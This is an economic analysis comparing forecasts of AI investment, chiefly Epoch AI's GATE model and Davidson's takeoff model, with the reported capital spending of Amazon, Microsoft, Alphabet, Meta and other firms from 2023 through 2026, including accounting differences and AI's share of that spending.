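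The same formula implies that, at five times the existing stock, one more dollar's worth of hardware costs the planner about $1,300. In q theory terms, the planner must value computing power at more than a thousand times its normal price. Even at $200 billion a year, the cost is $45, far more than any buyer was paying in 2024. The cost function may therefore be badly calibrated for the first few years.

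GATE's projected spending is largely due to price rises caused by a shortage, which Davidson's projection leaves out. The two models therefore differ much more in dollars than in chips.

### Why the best path spends so much so early

It's not obvious that a patient planner should hurry to buy hardware. Hardware efficiency starts out growing by 27.5 percent a year, and 30 percent of the existing stock fails each year. A buyer who waits a year therefore ends up with about 1.8 times as much working hardware per dollar as one who buys today. Buying early makes sense only if getting automation sooner brings a large benefit.

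For Potlogea and Ho, that prize is the world's $50 trillion a year of labor income. A simple sum shows how much one year could be worth. Suppose that AI adds nothing until it can do every task, and $50 trillion a year from then on. Suppose also that extra spending today is certain to bring that date forward by one year, and that the benefit counts in full no matter who receives it. The world then gains one extra year of $50 trillion, and

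value today = $50 trillion / (1 + r)^N,

where r is the discount rate and N is the number of years until the extra income arrives.

| Extra year arrives in | r = 5% | r = 10% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $31 trillion | $19 trillion | $8 trillion |
| 20 years | $19 trillion | $7.4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 30 years | $12 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $0.2 trillion |

The right column depends on how fast people are getting richer. Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives r = ρ + η × growth in consumption. With the model's defaults, r is a little over 9 percent when consumption per person grows by 3 percent a year, and almost 20 percent when it grows by 10 percent. Rapid growth therefore makes the prize larger but each dollar of it less valuable, because it goes to people who are already rich.

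At a 10 percent discount rate, an extra year of full automation two decades from now is worth $7.4 trillion today. One extra year would therefore not justify $25 trillion of spending, but several would. If heavy spending moved full automation from 20 years away to 10, the world would gain $50 trillion in each of years 11 to 20. That is worth about $118 trillion today, enough to pay for $25 trillion a year for five years. It is uncertain whether spending could bring automation forward by ten years, because each additional trillion dollars buys little extra hardware.

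A planner who cares about everyone would value AI for the extra output it produces. The $50 trillion of wages paid to the owners of AI instead of to workers is a transfer, which such a planner would ignore. But the extra output is worth about as much. In GATE, doubling the world's effective labor would raise output by 57 percent, or about $60 trillion a year, even with no new ordinary capital.

Expanding quickly is very expensive, which also favors an early start. A planner that wants a huge stock of compute in ten years has to spread the expansion over the whole decade instead of buying it all near the end. Training and research accumulate too, so work done in the first year is still useful in the tenth.

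Much of the money for this can come from other investment rather than consumption. The world saves around 27 percent of its output and normally puts most of that into houses, roads, factories and machines. If GATE's planner stopped all such investment for a year, ordinary capital would shrink by 6.5 percent and output by a little over 2 percent. Epoch's March 2025 announcement of *GATE* describes this kind of shift, in which substantial resources move from conventional capital to chip factories and data centers long before AI produces much of value. The model assumes that money not spent on housing can be spent on chips instead, but the builders who would have put up the houses can't make lithography machines.

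### From 10 to 24 percent of world output

Epoch has published several figures for the planner's early investment, and they seem to conflict.

| Published | What it covers | Share of world output | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Investment in compute supply | over 10% | about $11 trillion |
| March 2025 | All AI development, default settings | 20% | nearly $20 trillion |
| June 2025 | AI investment in 2025, default settings | 24% | $25 trillion |

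(The $11 trillion is 10 percent of the model's starting output of $110 trillion.)

The lowest figure is a minimum for spending on computing infrastructure. The March announcement puts it at about 50 times actual spending, which fits the paper's estimate of $200 billion for 2024. The 20 percent figure covers all AI development and is what the model assigns immediately at its default settings. The June figure from Potlogea and Ho describes much the same quantity. Rounding accounts for some of the difference, and Epoch may have changed the settings between March and June. The published defaults vary a little. For example, the paper's table limits software efficiency to 10,000 times the 2025 level, while the text below it gives a limit of 100,000 times.

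These figures cover more than hyperscaler capex, because they are worldwide and include chip factories, and the two larger ones appear to include research. That affects any comparison with company accounts, but research and factories could not explain a gap this wide.

Other models in which someone chooses the best path are little help in checking GATE's projections. GATE draws on Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, which links computing power to automation in a similar way, but that paper covers output and wages rather than a dollar budget for computing. The forward-looking side of the comparison therefore relies on GATE.

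### What the add-ons change

The default version assumes a planner who knows everything and captures every benefit. Epoch wrote optional add-ons that relax both assumptions, and Potlogea and Ho reported how these affected the first year's investment.

The R&D wedge is meant to represent companies that pay for research but see much of the benefit go to others. It makes the planner act as if research were less productive than it is. With a wedge of 10, investment in 2025 barely changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the wedge applies only to research and leaves purchases of computing hardware alone. It may also be mild even for research. The paper's formula divides the research budget by the wedge before raising it to the power of 0.14. Ten to the power of −0.14 is about 0.72, so on that reading the planner expects 28 percent less progress from a given budget, not 90 percent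 less. (An appendix describes the add-on differently, as underestimating returns by the full factor of 10.)

Uncertainty about how far automation will go has a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner even odds that automation would stop for good at 30 percent of tasks or eventually reach all of them. Together with the wedge, this uncertainty lowered the initial investment from 24 percent of world output to around 15 percent, or roughly $16 trillion.

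The planner keeps much of the spending despite an even chance of failure because failure in this model still brings a very large gain, though a smaller one than success. Automating 30 percent of tasks would raise output by about half, or some $55 trillion a year, which is more than the labor income that is supposed to justify the investment.

The add-on also gives the planner no reason to wait, because the two possible futures are identical until AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and the planner can find out which one it is in only by going past that point. Real investors can learn a lot by waiting, for example from how much customers pay for current AI models. They are also unsure about some things the planner still takes as known, such as how much compute automating the first 30 percent of tasks will take. The paper's own range for the compute needed for full automation runs from 10³³ to 10⁴¹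 FLOP.

A third add-on prevents workers from changing tasks, which makes the bottlenecks worse. With all three switched on, the world economy in the model still grows by 12 percent a year once AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

### How the authors explain the gap

Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why the planner's investment is so far above the world's. They suggest that companies capture only a small part of AI's benefits, but doubt that this fully explains the gap because the wedge has a weak effect. Investors may expect regulation that slows adoption, or heavy taxes on unusually large profits. Some tasks also need robots, whose future cost is unknown. Psychology could matter too, since people dislike odds they can't estimate, tend to assume that things will go on as normal, and follow others. GATE may also be wrong in some important way that investors can see.

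They treat the simulations as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, which they weigh against the harm that AI development might do. They take the direction of the result seriously but not the number. Epoch AI's documentation likewise describes the outputs as forecasts that hold only if the assumptions do and are more useful for general patterns than for quantities.

That is a reasonable way to treat most economic models, but the problem here is that if $25 trillion is not a prediction, spending a fiftieth or even a fifth as much would not refute the model. That leaves only the qualitative claim that forward-looking investors should spend heavily before the revenue arrives.

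### A planner is not a company

Most of the outside criticism is about having a planner, rather than competing investors, choose how much to invest. The economist Ben Golub, in a review for Epoch AI, called GATE an impressive achievement and recommended publishing it, but he wanted much more on how the planner's choices differ from those of actual investors. He explained that competing companies would invest just as the planner does if people could trade every future good and insure every risk, and if research had no effects on outsiders. The paper defends the planner on similar grounds, arguing that the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the important markets turn out to be competitive. It adds that a model of competing companies would need somewhat arbitrary assumptions about market structure.

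A company looks at its own profit, which differs from the social gain in two ways:

private gain = share of the social gain it keeps + profit it takes from rivals

Private investment can be too low or too high. If a training run costs $8 billion and creates $10 billion of value for the world, the planner would pay for it. A lab that keeps only $2 billion of that value and takes $5 billion of business from its competitors gains $7 billion, so it would not go ahead. If it takes $9 billion from competitors instead, it gains $11 billion and would go ahead even if the run cost $10.5 billion, which is more than the run is worth to the world.

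A lab may keep only a small share of the benefit from training a model. The GATE paper points out that a trained model can run in any number of copies without further training. That makes training much like research, and some of the benefit is likely to reach rivals who learn from the result. But GATE counts training compute as hardware, so it does not apply the R&D wedge to it. A fairer test would apply the wedge to training as well. In the simple calculation above, an investor that expected to keep a tenth of the $50 trillion would pay $740 billion for the extra year instead of $7.4 trillion.

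Discussing the model in Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin disagreed over whether companies' failure to capture the gains outweighs the incentive to race. Fradkin guessed that it does. Benzell was more worried about waste. Five leading labs that each train a similar AI model use five times as much compute as the planner would for the same result, so he would divide the growth model's training figures by five. He acknowledged that this might delay progress by only a year, because compute in the growth model grows so quickly. Duplication would raise a forecast of spending, however, because each lab still has to pay for its machines.

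Golub added that even from society's point of view, it isn't obvious that investment is too low. The people who control AI research don't bear the full burden of the dangers it creates, including political instability and the loss of control over weapons. The default planner doesn't count these harms, and a planner that did might choose to go more slowly.

Benzell's main complaint was about saving. Today about two-thirds of income goes to workers, but under full automation all of it would go to the owners of capital. How much the world saves would then depend on how much those owners saved. GATE has only one household, which owns everything and does all the work, so the model can't represent this effect. Governments could also change total saving by running large deficits or funding a national AI project. Benzell had earlier urged Tamay Besiroglu, one of GATE's creators, to let users set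 the saving rate.

A fixed saving rate would make GATE easier to use and probably more realistic in its early years, but the model would no longer be forward-looking. Total investment would follow the Solow rule, I = sY, and the model would closely resemble Davidson's. Users could learn what happens if the world invests a given share of its output in AI, but the model would no longer calculate what share is worth investing.

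### Robots, slow adoption and faster software

GATE assumes that a digital worker can replace a person at any task, including mining, cleaning and surgery. Epoch acknowledges in its announcement that AI would need equipment such as robots for many of these tasks, and says that leaving this equipment out of the model causes unrealistic results such as the immediate jump to 20 percent of output. According to the paper, separating physical from mental work would slow the calculations and require guesses about robots without the data to support them.

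The omission especially inflates the first year's spending, because it makes the gains from AI larger and earlier. Benzell supposed, for the sake of argument, that AI could do only a quarter of the world's work without new physical equipment. A quarter of $50 trillion is $12.5 trillion. One extra year of that amount, arriving in 20 years and discounted at 10 percent, is worth $1.9 trillion, compared with $7.4 trillion for the full $50 trillion.

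Adoption is also too fast in the model, where digital workers start on a task as soon as AI can do it and the computing costs less than the benefit. Fradkin raised the productivity J-curve, the idea that companies adopting a new technology spend years reorganizing before their output improves. Such a delay can matter as much as the size of the gain. At a 10 percent discount rate, moving the extra year from 10 years away to 20 cuts its value from $19 trillion to $7.4 trillion.

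In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Benzell and Fradkin both put the chance of growth like that at around one in a thousand, and Potlogea and Ho also call it extremely unlikely. With the most pessimistic settings that the online version accepts, Benzell still got 10 percent growth in 2030. He thought a model should allow for the possibility that nothing dramatic happens. Potlogea and Ho respond that they have already added several bottlenecks, and that adding more might simply force the model to give the answer they wanted. That's a fair defense of the claim that automation would eventually speed up growth, but a much weaker defense of a spending figure for 2025, which depends on how soon the payoff comes.

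Other critics find GATE too cautious. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it showed better than earlier models how revenue from AI pays for chip factories. But he objected that it effectively leaves out AI that is faster or better than people, which could speed up research or find quicker ways to build factories. The fast scenario on the website, meant to represent the 95th percentile, was much slower than his own middle estimate.

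Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from being criticized from both directions. But the errors don't necessarily cancel out, and they may even push the spending estimate in the same direction. Some of the researchers who find the model too conservative expect AI to improve its own software very quickly without many more chips. If they are right, automation would come sooner than in GATE, but hardware would matter less, and the best budget for chips and data centers in 2025 could be smaller than the planner's.

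## What the companies spent from 2023 to 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the four largest spenders, had capex of $155 billion in 2023 and about $410 billion in 2025. In October 2026 they expected to spend $720–740 billion that year. Apart from the 2025 total, the figures below come from Fitzgerald's quarterly tallies of the companies' accounts.

| Period | Capex of the four companies | Change from a year earlier |
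|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $155 billion | |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | +61% |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | +64% |
| 2026, first quarter | about $133 billion | |
| 2026, second quarter | $172 billion | +77% |
| 2026, third quarter | $210 billion | +84% |
| 2026, full year (October forecasts) | $720–740 billion | +76–80% |

The 2024 figure is calculated from Fitzgerald's remark that spending in the third quarter of 2026 equaled 84 percent of spending in all of 2024. He also puts the four companies' lifetime capital spending at just over $2 trillion, so about two-thirds of it dates from 2023 or later.

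Here is the same spending by company, in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 128 | 46 | 55 | 79 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 92 | 36 | 45 | 51 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 119 | 32 | 41 | 45 | 170 |
| Meta | 71 | 20 | 31 | 35 | 135–145 |

For 2025, the Alphabet and Meta entries are the midpoints of forecasts they gave that October, and the Microsoft entry is an estimate.

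To meet their forecasts, the four companies need to spend $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, about as much as in the third. Alphabet would have to raise its spending from $51.4 billion in the third quarter to $63–73 billion in the fourth, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

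The cash figures that Amazon (2026) published in October imply net purchases of about $172 billion in the first nine months of the year. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, reported third-quarter capex of $75.9 billion. Unless Amazon cuts its spending by more than a third in the fourth quarter, to about $48 billion, its total for the year will be well above $220 billion.

### Why totals for 2025 differ by $50 billion

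Published totals for the same four companies' capex in 2025 range from $359 billion to about $410 billion, partly because the companies define capex differently. Epoch AI compared the definitions they use on their earnings calls. Alphabet reports only the cash it paid for property and equipment. Meta adds the principal it repaid on finance leases, which are long leases accounted for much like purchases. Microsoft adds the full value of new finance leases, plus equipment it has received but not yet paid for.

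If Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet each began a ten-year finance lease worth $10 billion, Microsoft's reported capex would rise by $10 billion immediately. Meta's would rise by an average of $1 billion a year for ten years, and Alphabet's wouldn't change.

In the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft reported capex of $34.9 billion but paid only $19.4 billion in cash, according to Fitzgerald. Finance leases, mainly for large data center sites, made up another $11.1 billion, which leaves about $4 billion for unpaid bills. According to FactSet (2026), Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 was higher than analysts' estimates because of items such as finance leases.

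Even a single company's accounts can give several totals for capital spending. Amazon (2026) paid $131.8 billion for property and equipment in 2025. It subtracts the $3.5 billion it received back from sales and incentives to get its preferred measure, $128.3 billion. Adding $2.9 billion of new finance leases to the gross payments gives $134.7 billion. Adding the $10.2 billion increase in equipment received but not paid for brings the total to about $145 billion.

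Microsoft's figures are also hard to compare by calendar year because its fiscal year ends in June. S&P Global (2026) put Microsoft's capex for fiscal 2026 at $145.3 billion, including leases. About $73 billion of that fell in the first half of 2026, leaving about $72 billion for the second half of 2025. Adding roughly $46 billion from the first half of 2025 gives a total of just under $120 billion for calendar 2025, compared with just under $90 billion for fiscal 2025.

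These differences can explain the range of published totals. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together account for $290–295 billion of 2025 spending, depending on which Amazon figure one uses. A four-company total of $410 billion therefore leaves almost $120 billion for Microsoft, which matches its calendar-year capex including leases. A total of $359 billion leaves only about $64 billion, which is too low for Microsoft's capex including leases even in fiscal 2025, but is about what one would expect from that year's cash payments alone. The lower total probably combines the other three companies' calendar-year spending with Microsoft's cash spending in its fiscal year, which ended six months earlier. The higher total is therefore better for comparison with projections for 2025.

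### What capex leaves out

An accounting change at Microsoft cut its reported capex for 2026 by about $15 billion without changing what it planned to build. From July 2026, the company assumed that its data centers and offices would last 25 years instead of 15.

The longer life can change how American accounting rules classify a lease. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies usually take to mean at least 75 percent. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year life, so the same contract can become an operating lease, an ordinary rental that capex doesn't include. Microsoft's forecast for 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion as a result, and Fortune (2026) warned that the company's forecast for the following quarter was understated for the same reason.

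Under the old definition, the four companies' October forecasts would total $735–755 billion. The third-quarter figures are also not quite comparable with earlier ones. If half of the $15 billion fell in that quarter, Microsoft would have reported about $53 billion under the old definition instead of $45 billion, and the four-company total would have been almost $218 billion.

Amazon acquired $19.9 billion of assets under operating leases in 2025, almost seven times as much as under finance leases. The cash flow statement doesn't break these assets down by type, so some may be warehouses or offices. Epoch also excludes operating leases from its totals, partly because it lacks detailed data, and says its figures therefore understate investment in capacity.

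Some data center costs do not appear in the capex of the company using the data center because another company owns most of the building. Meta set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for a very large data center in Louisiana. In Fitzgerald's transcript of the October 2025 earnings call, Meta's chief financial officer said that capex had included part of the construction cost before the joint venture existed, and that Meta would then pay 20 percent of the remaining cost and record it under "other investing cash flows".

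Meta now has a similar 20 percent share in a Texas project, and the two projects together should cost $41 billion. Meta pays about $8 billion of that and outside investors pay the other $33 billion. Meta will start paying rent when it moves in, in 2028 and 2029. A world total based on the four companies' capex is therefore too low by roughly the cost of the buildings, though it may not leave out the machines inside.

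Amazon's total has the opposite problem, since it includes warehouses, delivery equipment and other things with little connection to AI. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that the $220 billion forecast covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. Over the past ten years, 44 percent of Amazon's capex has gone to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, but the share was 88 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 73 percent in the third.

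(Fitzgerald's post gives AWS capex in the third quarter as $51.1 billion, which would be only 65 percent. But his growth rates, like his 73 percent share, point to about $57 billion, so the dollar figure looks like a slip.)

Based on the $57 billion figure, Amazon's capex outside AWS rose from about $6 billion in the second quarter to about $21 billion in the third. That accounts for $15 billion of the four companies' $38 billion increase between those quarters. Some of this money may still be for AI uses such as warehouse robots, but it would be a mistake to attribute the record quarter entirely to a surge in data center construction.

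### Counting more companies

Epoch adds Oracle to the four and defines capital spending for all five as cash paid for property and equipment plus new finance leases. It takes the data from standardized tags in the companies' regulatory filings instead of their earnings calls. Epoch still has to estimate some leases. Meta, for example, doesn't tag them directly, so Epoch infers them from changes in Meta's leased assets.

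On this measure, the five companies' capex was nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. A curve fitted to quarterly spending from mid-2023 through 2025 gives growth of 72 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 66 to 78 percent. If the trend continued, the five would spend $770 billion in 2026. Company statements and analysts' projections at the time pointed to somewhat slower growth, but forecasts have since risen to about the trend. With the other four at $720–740 billion, Oracle would need to spend only $30–50 billion for the group to reach $770 billion, ignoring differences in how capex is defined.

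The research firm TrendForce also includes the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It forecasts that the nine companies' capex will rise 106 percent to $957 billion in 2026, then another 60 percent to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

The 106 percent growth rate is hard to reconcile with the other counts. It implies that nine companies spent only $465 billion in 2025, less than Epoch's total for five of them. TrendForce must be leaving out something that Epoch counts, most likely finance leases. The growth rate also requires capex at Oracle and the Chinese companies to at least double in a year. That could happen, but the $957 billion is more useful as a rough estimate of 2026 spending than as evidence of how fast spending is growing.

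Even nine companies do not account for all of the world's AI spending. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The rest belongs to Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers, AI labs that build for themselves and many others. Because the five companies' share rose, their combined capex probably grew somewhat faster than the world's AI spending over those two years.

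### How much of the money is for AI

Outsiders have to estimate the AI share of capital spending, and Epoch doesn't do so for its capex series. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the share for the five largest spenders at roughly 75 percent, or $450 billion of the $600 billion it then expected for 2026. The same share of the four companies' current forecasts would be about $550 billion.

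AI's share of this spending is at most about 95 percent. That figure excludes only what Amazon spends outside AWS and counts every data center as AI, though companies also use data centers for other work.

Another way to estimate the AI share is to start from what the companies spent before the boom. If all of the $155 billion they spent in 2023 was for ordinary purposes and that spending never grew, the AI share in 2026 would be 79 percent. If ordinary spending grew by 20 percent a year, it would reach about $268 billion in 2026, and the AI share would be 63 percent. These calculations tend to underestimate the AI share because some of the 2023 money was already for AI. A reasonable range for the four companies' AI spending in 2026 is therefore about $460–690 billion, with $550 billion as a middle guess.

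Better disclosure might not make AI spending much easier to separate from other capital spending, because AI and ordinary computing increasingly share equipment. Microsoft spent about two-thirds of its capex in the second quarter of 2026 on short-lived assets, mainly graphics chips and ordinary processors, and said that customers' products use both. An AI agent that searches a database or tests a program runs partly on machines that are not usually considered AI hardware. Longer-lived assets are no easier to classify, because data centers can last for decades and hold any kind of server. They made up 35 percent of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure.

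The term "AI" also covers uses that have little to do with the growth models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that Meta split its AI chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025. Recommender systems choose which posts and advertisements people see, and expanding them won't automate much of the world's work. Meta has since moved toward frontier AI, but it isn't clear by how much.

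### Where the AI labs fit in

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to the media reports that Epoch uses. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic reportedly spent a little over 40 percent as much as OpenAI in 2025, or about $7 billion. Its spending was around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was expected to reach $6 billion in the second. Even if quarterly spending then stayed at that level, Anthropic would spend $21 billion over the year, and the two labs together would spend about $71 billion.

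Most of this money pays for machines already counted in the hyperscalers' capex. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, according to Herrera's report on the prospectus for its stock market listing.

Suppose a cloud company buys a cluster for $10 billion and rents it to a lab for $3 billion a year over five years. The lab's $15 billion in rent has to cover the machines, electricity, staff and profit. Adding the rent to the capex gives $25 billion, which counts the machines twice. It also combines spending from different times, because the cloud company pays for the cluster at the start and the lab pays rent over five years.

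The labs also rent some machines from companies outside the four, including Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing capacity at its competitor xAI's Colossus data centers in Memphis. The four-company total excludes spending on those machines, but adding their owners' capex would include it.

Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. It measures compute in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that led the market in 2023. Epoch calculated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, based on the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centers. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a million or more.

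The world total is less certain. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but chips take time to install. If they enter use three months after sale, about 16 million were running, and if they take six months, about 12 million were. Epoch calls all these estimates more tentative than its usual data. The estimates also leave out the machines on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including those machines might add about a quarter to each lab's total.

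xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta bring the five best-equipped developers to something under half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, recommender systems, and AI for images, robotics and biology. The two leading labs are catching up, though. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, against threefold for the world's stock in 2025. If both labs kept to fourfold growth and the world to threefold, their combined share would rise from 15–20 percent to 20–27 percent by the end of 2026.

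### Higher prices and more machines

Part of the increase in spending is due to higher prices. In July 2026 Amazon raised its capex forecast for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. The new forecast is 71 percent higher than its 2025 capex. If memory explains the whole $20 billion difference, the increase is only 56 percent at the prices Amazon expected in February. The $200 billion forecast may already have included some price rises, in which case the increase in equipment is even smaller.

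Microsoft also mentioned higher component prices in the second quarter. In the third quarter, about three quarters of its capex went on short-lived assets, and *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reported that this included higher memory and storage costs. Alphabet instead attributed the increase in its forecast to suppliers delivering capacity faster. Its additional spending is for getting machines sooner, while most of Amazon's covers higher prices for machines it had already planned to buy.

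The hourly price of renting a graphics chip also rose by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. A lab's computing bill can therefore grow quickly even when it uses the same number of chips.

The quantity of computing has nevertheless grown faster than spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means it doubles about every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in large numbers, it had grown about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Spending and quantity are related by

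growth in computing power bought = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar.

With spending growing about 1.7-fold a year, computing power per dollar of capex must have grown about 1.5-fold a year. Better chips explain much of this, since Epoch estimates that chips' computing power per dollar has historically risen about 30 percent a year. Combined with the growth in spending, that would increase total computing power 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). The rest may reflect a shift within capex toward AI chips and away from ordinary servers and warehouses. It could also be partly error, because the spending and computing power data don't cover exactly the same companies or months.

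Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's AI chips from its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65 percent, to roughly 800,000. The total computing power shipped doubled, rising faster than the number of chips because the newer chips were more powerful.

Peak computing power also differs from useful work. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure would be more relevant to a growth model that tracks the number of digital workers. Davidson's chip-based projection does not exactly match either the capex totals or the 2.5-fold growth in computing power, because capex includes price rises caused by shortages and computing power includes improvements in the chips.

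### Spending as a share of GDP

American GDP was about $28 trillion in 2023 and should be about $32 trillion in 2026, while world GDP should rise from about $106 trillion to about $123 trillion. With these round numbers, the four companies' capex has quadrupled as a share of output in three years.

| Year | Four-company capex | Relative to US GDP | Relative to world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 0.15% |
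| 2024 | $250 billion | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2025 | $410 billion | 1.3% | 0.35% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $730 billion | 2.3% | 0.6% |

If three quarters of the companies' 2026 capital spending is for AI, their AI spending equals about 1.7 percent of American GDP and 0.45 percent of world GDP.

The American percentages show the size of the spending rather than its contribution to the American economy. These companies also build data centers in Europe, Asia and elsewhere, and many of the chips in their American data centers come from abroad. National accounts add an imported server to investment and then subtract it as an import, so buying one adds nothing directly to American GDP.

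In May 2026 Epoch expected AI spending by all companies worldwide to approach an annualized $1 trillion during 2026, or almost 1 percent of world GDP and 3 percent of American GDP. An annualized figure extends a short period's pace to a full year, so it is higher than the year's total when spending is rising. The four companies' $210 billion in the third quarter is $840 billion annualized.

The five hyperscalers' spending gives a rough check on the world total for 2026. If they spend $770 billion, three quarters of it on AI, and make up 71 percent of world AI spending, as they do of AI compute, the world will spend a little over $800 billion on AI, or about 0.7 percent of world GDP. The true figure could easily be $200 billion higher or lower, mostly because the share of the hyperscalers' spending that goes to AI is uncertain.

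## The projections set against the record

Davidson's growth rate, applied to the 2022 AI chip market, gives less than $50 billion of spending for 2026. The true figure is probably around $800 billion, far below the $25 trillion that GATE's planner would have spent in 2025.

The table below gives the projections and outcomes in the same units. Davidson published growth rates rather than dollar totals, so the FTM row starts from his estimate of a $20 billion market for AI chips. The *AI 2027* row uses Dean's (2025) estimates of data center spending for that scenario, published in *Compute Forecast*. Aschenbrenner's row comes from *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* in *Situational Awareness*, with the 2025 figure filled in by assuming a constant growth rate.

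The last row is an estimate, because nobody publishes a world total for AI capex alone. The 2026 figure comes from a Goldman Sachs (2026) model that derives spending from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's data center revenue: $494 billion on compute, $232 billion on data centers and $39 billion on power. The 2025 figure starts with the nearly half a trillion dollars that Epoch AI counted for five hyperscalers. Three quarters of that is assumed to be for AI, and dividing by the five companies' 71 percent share of the world's AI compute gives the world total.

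| | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | Share of GWP | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTM | AI chips at fixed prices | $35–40 billion | $45–50 billion | 0.04% | 22–25% |
| GATE, default | All AI investment, with research | $25 trillion | – | 24% (2025) | jumps at once |
| GATE, wedge and uncertainty | All AI investment, with research | $16 trillion | – | 15% (2025) | jumps at once |
| Aschenbrenner | All AI investment | $275 billion | $500 billion | 0.4% | 83% (2024–26) |
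| *AI 2027* | AI data centers | $400 billion | $600 billion | 0.5% | 76% (2023–26) |
| Record, four companies | All capex, AI or not | $410 billion | $730 billion | 0.6% | 68% (2023–26) |
| Record, nine companies | All capex, AI or not | $465 billion | $957 billion | 0.8% | 106% (one year) |
| Record, whole world | AI capex only | about $500 billion | $765 billion | 0.6% | about 90% (2023–26) |

### Growth

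Four-company capex went from about $155 billion in 2023 to a forecast $730 billion in 2026:

730 / 155 = 4.7, and the cube root of 4.7 is 1.68.

Actual spending grew by 68 percent a year. Davidson's rule for a world that has already woken up to AI projects growth by a factor of 1.9 over the same three years. At these rates, the ratio of actual to projected spending doubles about every two years and four months. Davidson had said he would be surprised by growth above 40 percent, which is 49 percent with annual compounding, so actual growth exceeds even his wide range.

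The gap is larger for AI spending alone. If AI's share of capex has risen since 2023, AI spending has grown by more than 68 percent a year. Dean put the world's AI data center spending at $110 billion in 2023. Goldman's figure of $765 billion is about seven times that, which implies growth of 91 percent a year over three years. The two estimates use different methods, so this rate is imprecise, but no plausible correction would lower it to 25 percent.

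Shortage prices cannot explain the difference, even though Davidson measures spending at fixed chip prices. Buyers would have to be paying about two and a half times as much for the same chips, but the number of chips sold has grown too fast for that. Dividing Epoch AI's 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power sold by Dean's 1.35-fold yearly improvement in the chips shows that their number grew about 1.85-fold a year. Over two years that is a factor of 3.4, compared with 1.6 under the FTM's rule.

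The rule does fit an earlier period. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count in which the same four companies spent $31 billion a decade ago. Their capex then grew by 22 to 26 percent a year through 2023, depending on whether "a decade ago" means 2015 or 2016. This is almost exactly the rate Davidson chose based on chip factories and wartime munitions. Extending that growth from 2023 gives a projection of $280–310 billion for 2026.

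Davidson's growth rate may also prove right later, once AI chips can no longer displace other chips on existing production lines. Dean estimated that AI chips took up at most 3 percent of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and that doubling every year would bring them to no more than about 40 percent by 2027. After that, he expected a shortage of production capacity to slow growth in the number of chips from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold, which is Davidson's rate. On this reading, the FTM's long-run limit on growth is sensible, but the model leaves out several years in which AI could take over capacity from phone and laptop chips.

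Goldman Sachs' baseline also slows sharply, growing only 16 percent a year from 2026 to reach $1.6 trillion in 2031. But it dates from March 2026 and already looks low. It puts worldwide AI spending at $1 trillion in 2027, and by October Fitzgerald thought the four largest companies would probably spend that much on capex by themselves.

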